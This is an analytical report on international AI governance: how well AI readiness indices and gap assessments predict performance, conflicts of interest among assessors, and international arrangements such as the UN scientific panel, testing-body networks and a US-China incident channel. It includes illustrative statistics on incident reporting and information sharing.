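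Trust predicted infections better than preparedness scores did. Bollyky and colleagues estimate that infections worldwide would have been 40% lower if people everywhere had trusted one another at least as much as Danes do, assuming that trust was the cause. They also note that the Joint External Evaluation was meant to help each country plan its own improvements, not to compare countries. That is a fair defence of the evaluation, but it doesn't justify using the scores to rank countries. Another possible defence is that adjusting for income hides part of the effect of preparedness, because rich countries spend money on laboratories and hospital beds.

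The newest study, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), suggests why the results conflict. It compared 59 countries over five years. Across all of them, higher index scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the association mostly disappeared within the separate groups of advanced and emerging economies. The index separated richer countries from poorer ones but gave little help in choosing between two countries at a similar level of development.

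That study split 59 countries into two groups, which makes a real effect harder to detect, and its sample leaves out many poor countries that lack monthly death records. It also uses the 2021 edition of the index, so it doesn't test a forecast made before the pandemic. Two components of the index, early detection and general risk, were still associated with lower excess mortality in 2021 after accounting for countries' economic group. Parts of an index may therefore be more useful than its total.

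### What a test of AI readiness would need

Nobody has yet shown that countries with high AI readiness respond to incidents faster or better. A convincing test would need readiness grades fixed before the incidents happened and a list of incidents that researchers compiled the same way for every country. If the researchers relied on government records, the best-prepared countries would appear to have the most incidents, as happened with deaths from COVID-19.

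For each incident, the researchers would need to know how severe it was, when it began, and when someone noticed, reported and contained it. They would also need a measure of how much each country uses AI, and would have to compare countries of similar wealth. Time to containment is a better outcome to measure than the number of incidents, which rises with the use of AI.

Even then, 24 countries might be too few, because any correlation weaker than about 0.40 would fail the usual 5% test of statistical significance. Researchers would need about 85 countries with usable incidents to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.30.

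The incidents of 2026 fall far short of this. The attack on Hugging Face tested OpenAI more than any government, and the detection date is missing for the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal. The two events were also so different that comparing their response times would mean little.

Two clean comparisons would also not be enough to show that readiness speeds up a country's response. Suppose the better-prepared of two countries responds faster 70% of the time if readiness helps and 50% of the time if it doesn't. The better-prepared country would then respond faster in both comparisons 49% of the time if readiness helps and 25% of the time if it doesn't. That result is only about twice as likely if readiness helps, so it shouldn't change a sceptic's mind much.

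Researchers could check the grades sooner by running a drill. With the consent of a senior official in each country, they could send the same invented incident to every official reporting channel on the same day and measure how long each took to give a useful reply. If countries with an A for incident reporting took as long to answer as countries with a B, the grade would be a poor guide to speed. A drill can't show whether a faster answer would prevent harm.

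### Who wrote the map and who paid

A reader should also check whether the authors had something to gain from the result. Zeng and colleagues received funding for the AGILE Index from a Chinese national science programme and Beijing's science commission, and Zeng sits on two Chinese national bodies on AI governance and ethics. In the 2025 edition, China and the United States swapped places, putting China first.

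All this is reason for someone else to check the judgements behind China's score, but it doesn't prove bias, and the same lead scientist's safety index had put China third a few months earlier. One reason Zeng and colleagues give for the swap is that China had "more consistent and stable" policies, but stability is an advantage only if the policies are good.

The World Internet Conference assessment has a smaller conflict of the same kind. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which co-led the work, also produces ForesightSafety Bench, a set of safety tests for AI models. Countries earn credit for safety benchmarks that domestic organisations publish, so the assessors' own product could count towards China's grade.

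Readers can check how much such conflicts affect the main findings by leaving out the authors' country. Without China, the count for incident reporting would be five or six of 23 countries (22% or 26%) instead of 25%, so the conclusion about the group barely changes. A reader interested in China in particular would need an independent team to regrade it using the source documents that the assessors recorded for each answer.

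### Raising a grade with paperwork

Governments also have an interest in how they are graded, and some grades are easier to raise than others. In the AGILE Index, a country gets 100 points on one indicator for having published a national AI strategy. All 40 countries have done so, so the indicator no longer distinguishes between them. On general AI law, a country gets 50 points for having a publicly available draft. Indonesia had plans for a law but no public draft, so it got 0 points. Publishing a draft would have added about 0.6 points to its total score, whether or not the draft ever became law.

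The World Internet Conference assessment has stricter tier rules, since many of the higher grades require a record of what officials did. The table shows the highest grade a country can get on each of six indicators with only laws, published documents, formal schemes and memberships.

| Indicator | Highest tier from paperwork | What is enough | Countries in S or A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | S | Standards, a certification scheme, a work plan and a seat on the international committee | 16 |
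| Disclosure | A | A labelling law, one company's safety commitment and official guidance | 10 |
| Independent verification | A | Legal requirements for assessment before use and supervision afterwards | 10 |
| Cross-border warnings | B | A signed agreement that covers AI | 7 |
| Incident reporting | B | A legal duty to report | 6 |
| Deployment controls | B | A licensing rule and a company's description of its access controls | 5 |

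The three indicators on which countries can earn an A through paperwork have the most countries in the top tiers. Some of the apparent strength in standards and disclosure may therefore come from publishing documents. The pattern has exceptions. About 40% of countries reached the top tiers for incident response, where an A requires an exercise or a real incident. Only seven reached them for resources and capacity, although a dedicated post, binding rules for government use of AI and a training programme for civil servants would be enough for an A.

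Publishing a document is often worthwhile, since a hospital, for example, can follow an emergency procedure only if it has a copy. But the grade is the same whether or not anyone uses the document. Requiring a record of action helps, but a government can stage the action too. A country with a single AI rule can raise its grade for laws and policies from B to A by holding one regulatory meeting about one AI product.

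A reader can find out what a rise in grade means by looking up which yes-or-no answers changed between two editions. If a country moved from B to A for independent verification because its parliament passed a law, perhaps no one has examined an AI system yet. An official deciding whether to rely on that country's test results should ask to see a result.

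## How international partnerships make maps and act on them

A government usually needs a sharing arrangement to see another country's unpublished test results. Partnerships between countries also produce many of the findings that officials use to identify gaps in AI safety research and risk response. Four of these partnerships published findings in 2026. They differ in who writes the findings, who can object to them and what evidence the writers see.

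### Four ways to approve a finding

The *International AI Safety Report* sums up the evidence on what advanced AI can do and how it might cause harm. According to the AAP press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, over 100 independent experts wrote the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the project, and he and his colleagues list the UK's AI Security Institute as its secretariat. In the first edition, the writers had full discretion over the content, so advisers could object to a passage but couldn't remove it.

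The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. It has 40 members from 37 countries, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. The UN says they serve in their personal capacity, independent of any government, company or institution. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the panel's evidence.

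The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, brings together governments and the public bodies that test models. Nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, founded it with the EU in November 2024. China was not a founding member. Thurnherr notes that the founding members promised to share research findings, test results and technical tools "as appropriate", which leaves each member to decide what to share. In February 2026 the network published the areas where its members agree on how to run automated tests.

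The World Internet Conference programme, which produced the 24-country assessment, lists contributors from dozens of organisations, including SaferAI, the British Standards Institution and Sri Lanka's computer emergency team. But all 11 members of its writing group work at institutions in Beijing. The World Internet Conference says the conclusions are the writing group's own and don't represent the position of any contributor or country. Contributors could therefore comment without endorsing the conclusions, and readers can't tell who disagreed with what.

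| | *International AI Safety Report* | UN scientific panel | Network of testing bodies | World Internet Conference programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Sum up evidence on advanced AI | Assess AI's opportunities, risks and effects | Improve and compare tests | Report yearly on frontier AI risks and governance |
| Who writes | Over 100 independent experts | 40 experts | Members jointly | 11 people in Beijing |
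| Who may object | Nominated advisers, without a veto in the first edition | Panel members | Presumably any member, since it publishes consensus | Contributors, but the writing group decides |
| Main evidence | Existing research | Existing research | Members' own tests | Public documents |
| Gaps reported in 2026 | Measuring and reducing risks before release | Testing of governance frameworks; poorer countries' ability to audit AI | None by country; it published agreed testing practices | Incident reporting, deployment controls and cross-border warnings |

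The network's members have the best evidence of the four because some of them test unreleased models, but they also have the most to keep secret. The World Internet Conference writers had only public documents, so they could publish everything they used.

A partnership can give governments more control over a text, as the UN's climate panel does by having them approve its summaries line by line. If 30 governments had this power over a report on AI, and each had an independent 5% chance of blocking a given sentence, that sentence would have only about a 21% chance of being approved. Those governments would find it awkward to disown an approved sentence later. Independent experts can write more bluntly, but ministers can ignore them more easily.

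Tanner and colleagues summarize a private July discussion among policy specialists, some of whom saw the *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel converging on the same problems, including gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before release. This agreement is limited confirmation because Bengio chairs one project, co-chairs the other and led the Singapore Consensus. The World Internet Conference similarly found that independent checking is weak. Its finding is somewhat better confirmation because other people led that work, though its writers cite both earlier reports.

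### From a finding to somebody's job

According to The Next Web (2026), the UN panel found more than 40 governance frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines worldwide and described them as fragmented and rarely tested to see whether they work. UN News adds that the panel saw a need for stronger independent evaluation and common standards. The co-chairs made no recommendations, so no particular government or agency has to meet that need.

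For a finding to lead to action, somebody has to define the gap precisely, assign it an owner, find the money, set a deadline and measure the result. Suppose a survey finds that a country has nobody on duty at night to answer foreign warnings about AI incidents. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one desk staffed takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or at least five once holidays are included. At $80,000 each, five people cost $400,000 a year. The government could make the interior ministry responsible, budget the $400,000 and set a deadline of 30 June 2027. A foreign partner could then test whether the desk is staffed by calling without notice at 3 a.m. on a Sunday.

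The plan can fail if any of these elements is missing. Without an owner, each ministry may assume that another is hiring. The country could also get credit for a desk where nobody answers the phone if the test call is left out.

The World Internet Conference's own proposals are strong in naming specific activities and in planning an annual series, which allows another look next year. But they assign the work to broad groups such as "government bodies" and "businesses", with no budgets or dates. The programme had little choice, because it can't give orders to governments. It could still have asked each government which office would take on a task, and published the replies.

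The UN process has a different weakness. Specialists whose views Tanner and colleagues summarise pointed out that the panel has a three-year mandate, but the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss the panel's findings, is currently mandated to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027. Unless the General Assembly extends the dialogue, the panel could still be measuring gaps after the dialogue has ended. The panel also plans a brief on whether governance instruments work, which should help it measure those gaps.

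### Which incident arrangements exist

The World Internet Conference paper proposes that countries use the same fields in incident reports, name specialists whom other countries can contact, agree on when to escalate a warning, and rehearse their responses together.

| Proposal | What exists | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Common reporting fields | The OECD's voluntary framework | A duty to use it |
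| Contacts abroad | Networks of national computer emergency teams; a planned US–China channel | Staff known to be responsible for AI incidents |
| Escalation rules and response deadlines | National rules, and some within the EU | A threshold shared by rival powers |
| Joint exercises | Multinational drills that include AI scenarios | Participation by most of the 24 countries, as far as public records show |

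At least seven of the 24 countries assessed have taken part in a multinational exercise with an AI scenario since 2024. The assessment's tier rules require this for an A on cross-border warnings, and seven countries got an A or better. The true number may be higher, because a country that had joined an exercise but had neither a sharing agreement nor a joint safety notice would get a B.

It is less clear what those exercises tested. The assessors looked for them in the reports of regional groups such as APCERT, which connects computer emergency teams in Asia and the Pacific. A drill about criminals using AI to write malware would be useful practice for these teams, but it wouldn't show whether a developer in one country could reach a regulator in another when the developer's own AI agent was doing the damage. The writers point to Polaris II as a possible model. This World Health Organization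 exercise in April 2026 tested how countries exchange information and move staff during an outbreak.

Joining an emergency network is much easier than getting practice, and a country that has only joined gets no more than a C. Membership is still worth having because a shared network needs far fewer links than separate hotlines. Direct lines between all 24 countries would number 276 (24 × 23 ÷ 2), while a shared directory requires each country to keep only one contact up to date. At an invented cost of $400,000 each, 24 permanently staffed desks would cost $9.6 million a year, slightly less than the lower estimate of the US testing centre's budget.

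Partners also have to agree on what counts as an incident. New York and California have coordinated their definitions, according to Tanner and colleagues. Agreeing on definitions is probably the easiest form of cooperation, and Thurnherr lists incident definitions among the information that testing bodies can safely share by default. Without a shared definition, one government could send warnings about events that another wouldn't record.

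### The channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, the White House announced a bilateral channel for incidents and a separate dialogue on risks and benefits. The Chinese government confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which match closely except that the American one refers to "SI", for super intelligence, and the Chinese one to "AI". Trump's administration uses SI as another name for AI, so the difference may be only stylistic, but it could matter later if one side argued that the agreement did not cover failures of ordinary AI systems.

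On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the US and Chinese governments were setting up the channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, also quotes him as saying he expects the two countries to share good practice on testing models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no one had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

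The effort to close the gap therefore has senior backing. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes earlier meetings between Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, to create the dialogue. Both governments also promised a further exchange by the end of November, but that deadline doesn't cover opening the channel. Reports on the two presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen that month, describe an understanding about military AI and don't mention a first call or a test of the line.

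Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other and assign technical staff. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

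The July attack on Hugging Face would have met Triolo's threshold if Washington counted break-ins in the United States. But under Chan's threshold, officials would first have had to decide whether the economic harm was serious, which could easily have taken days.

Without a federal reporting requirement, the American side may have no information to pass on. In this hypothetical example, four things must happen for a warning to reach Beijing in time to help.

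| Step | Chance now | With a legal duty to report | With a perfect response in Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer notices quickly | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| It tells the US government | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Officials decide to warn China | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| The Chinese office acts on the warning | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| All four | 27% | 40% | 34% |

With these figures, a reporting duty at home improves the channel more than a flawless foreign partner would. Other figures could reverse the order, but a hotline can't help if the company tells nobody.

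The US and Chinese governments have reasons to keep the arrangement modest. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to AI chips on 16 November, four days before Bessent described the military understanding. He also called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The understanding is that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but it doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Outsiders could therefore check compliance only against Bessent's description.

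Rivals need an incident line more than allies do because they are more likely to mistake an accident for an attack. If an American company's agent disabled a Chinese power station, a quick, credible message could stop Beijing from assuming that Washington had ordered it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before such an emergency. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) is more pessimistic about the politics and suggests that rapid progress on global governance may become feasible only in a crisis. If both are right, the governments may not settle their thresholds until after the first incident that requires them.

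### Capacity building on paper and in practice

Before the Global Dialogue's first session in July, its organisers collected over 1,500 written submissions. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Capacity building can also improve safety, for example by creating a team that can test a hospital's AI system, but the two priorities compete when a government would rather spend the money on data centres.

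"Capacity building" is a poor label for comparing programmes because it covers such different work. In the World Internet Conference paper, it means evaluation tools, teaching materials in local languages and long-term technical support. The AI for Good Global Commission, a body of about 44 heads of state, UN officials and company executives, gives priority to the 2.2 billion people who are offline. Getting them online may be a better use of money, but it wouldn't help a regulator investigate an incident.

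| Programme | Commitment | What had happened by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly resolution of July 2024 | International cooperation on AI capacity building | UN discussions continued, including at the July dialogue |
| AI for Good Global Commission | Narrowing the divide for people without internet access | A first meeting on 8 July |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Beneficial, safe and fair AI development | 29 countries had signed the founding agreement |
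| Pax Silica, a US-led group on technology supply chains | Three expected awards, of $1 million to $50 million each | The State Department had published a call for applications |

The UN's funding is also mostly still only proposed. An advisory body to the secretary-general, António Guterres, recommended a global fund for AI in 2024, and at the July dialogue he called for guaranteed access to AI for developing countries. UN agencies such as UNESCO and the ITU do run training, and the World Internet Conference assessors searched their programme lists for evidence. But these lists don't show whether the training made officials more capable.

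China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and its tentative headquarters is in Shanghai. The specialists in Tanner and colleagues' summary doubted its substance. They saw few high-level signatories, no Western countries and few African ones, and called the organisation more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. The World Internet Conference report describes it more favourably, as one of several platforms for cooperation. Neither source is neutral. The American summary reports anonymous remarks and comes from an institution that receives donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, while the other report's writers all work in Beijing. Both accounts report the signatures, but countries had agreed to create the organisation only a month earlier, so it was too early in August to expect it to have done much.

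The same specialists suggested that China had helped other countries more through open models than through diplomacy. A ministry with its own engineers can adapt an open model to a local language, which is a form of help even though no government promised it. The ministry also becomes responsible for testing the model.

Pax Silica comes closest to having a path from a finding to action, with an owner, a range of funding and a planned pilot with Panama's ports and customs authorities. If the pilot works, a second phase will extend it to other members. This shows that governments can write such a plan when they want to, but the money is for a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals, not for AI safety.

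For safety programmes, the World Internet Conference paper suggests measuring whether people use, maintain and update the tools they receive. Suppose a $500,000 course trains 100 officials in testing AI systems. A year later, 60 are still in relevant jobs, and 30 of those have tested a system. The course cost $5,000 for each person trained, but nearly $17,000 for each person who used the training. That may still be good value, but a donor would need the second figure to compare the course with, say, paying the salaries of a regional testing team.

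### What partners keep from one another

The network's phrase "as appropriate" allows an institute to share nothing. To make the decision less arbitrary, Thurnherr proposes asking whether the information is sensitive or proprietary, and whether a leak could help somebody build more capable AI or threaten national security. If both answers are no, the institute should share the information with the whole network. If either is yes, it should hold the information back for now, or perhaps give it to one trusted ally. If neither is yes but at least one is unclear, officials should decide case by case.

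She sees three benefits in sharing. Common standards make it harder for a developer to move to the country with the weakest rules, openness builds trust, and institutes that know one another's plans can avoid accidentally duplicating work. Even advice on recruiting and organising a testing team can help a new institute, without revealing any company's secrets.

Thurnherr's rule is hardest to apply to incidents. A detailed report of a cyber incident at a frontier developer is in the most restricted of her three categories, because it could show a thief how to steal a model. A foreign government may want the same details to protect its own systems. One way around this is to warn partners immediately about the type of attack and the systems affected, and send the technical explanation once the developer has fixed the flaw. Thurnherr also allows for less detailed versions, but these work only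 if the first message contains enough for the recipient to act on.

The case for wider access starts with a warning from the UN panel, reported by The Next Web, that poorer countries may be unable to build, inspect or audit the AI systems they increasingly rely on. If institutes in a few rich countries share results only with one another, other countries have to accept their conclusions on trust. The specialists in the July discussion also wanted a community of independent evaluators beyond the public institutes, and more data on how people use AI after release.

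Sharing a document with more readers can uncover more mistakes, but it also makes a leak more likely. In the next table, each institute independently has a 2% chance of leaking a document in a year and a 20% chance of noticing a flaw in the test the document describes.

| Institutes with the document | Chance of at least one leak | Chance that somebody finds the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 20% |
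| 3 | 6% | 49% |
| 10 | 18% | 89% |
| 30 | 45% | 99.9% |

Expanding sharing from one institute to ten adds 16 points of risk and 69 points of benefit, while expanding it from ten to 30 adds another 27 points of risk and only 11 of benefit. A group of about ten might be sensible for sharing a method of drawing dangerous knowledge out of a model. Every country should have a guide to writing incident reports, since a leak would do no harm.

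The example doesn't specify which ten to include, though a tester from Nairobi could add more than another institute from a rich country. The choice also affects fairness, because a country left out of the first ten can't check whether its exclusion was justified. The July specialists suggested a useful compromise, separating what developers should disclose to everyone from what they should give only to institutions and evaluators.

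Overlapping membership spreads expertise faster than evidence, because commercial secrecy limits what even willing partners can share. The British institute, for example, is the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*, and its staff may know of a test result that would strengthen the report but that they aren't free to pass on.

If a country joins both an American-led group and the Shanghai organisation, each side may worry about what the country passes to the other. Some July participants feared that Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization together would encourage governments to see AI governance as a contest between two blocs. After the US government held up the release of Fable 5, even many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models.

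### Looking for a decision that followed a map

California's SB 53 is the clearest candidate for a decision influenced by one of the four partnerships. Tanner and colleagues report that its public reporting provisions draw on the state's own report on frontier AI and on the *International AI Safety Report*. The law covers most of the path to action. It gives incident reports an owner and deadlines, and it requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027, which could serve as a later measurement.

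It is uncertain how much credit the international report deserves. SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required companies to report safety incidents, and the first full edition of the international report came out four months after the veto. The report may have strengthened the argument for incident reporting or shaped the wording, but the idea was older. The report is also a review of evidence rather than a comparison that showed California falling behind.

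The report's influence on vocabulary is easier to see. According to the July specialists, its division of risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks now appears in Chinese AI law and guides work on tracking those risks. Officials who use the same categories can compare findings, but this doesn't mean that anyone has filled a gap.

The grant for the African safety hub is the closest example of a funding decision based on a map of gaps, though the funders might have made the grant without the Global Center on AI Governance's survey.

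No budget, law or new institution can yet be traced with confidence to a published gap map. Neither the World Internet Conference's chapter on cooperation nor Tanner and colleagues' review of the summer's summits mentions such a case. This is only weak evidence that gap maps have had no effect, because neither was meant to identify such cases and ministers often use a report without citing it. The 24-country assessment is also too new to have changed much. If next year's edition finds stable incident reporting in eight countries instead of six, someone will need to ask the two additional governments whether the first edition influenced them.
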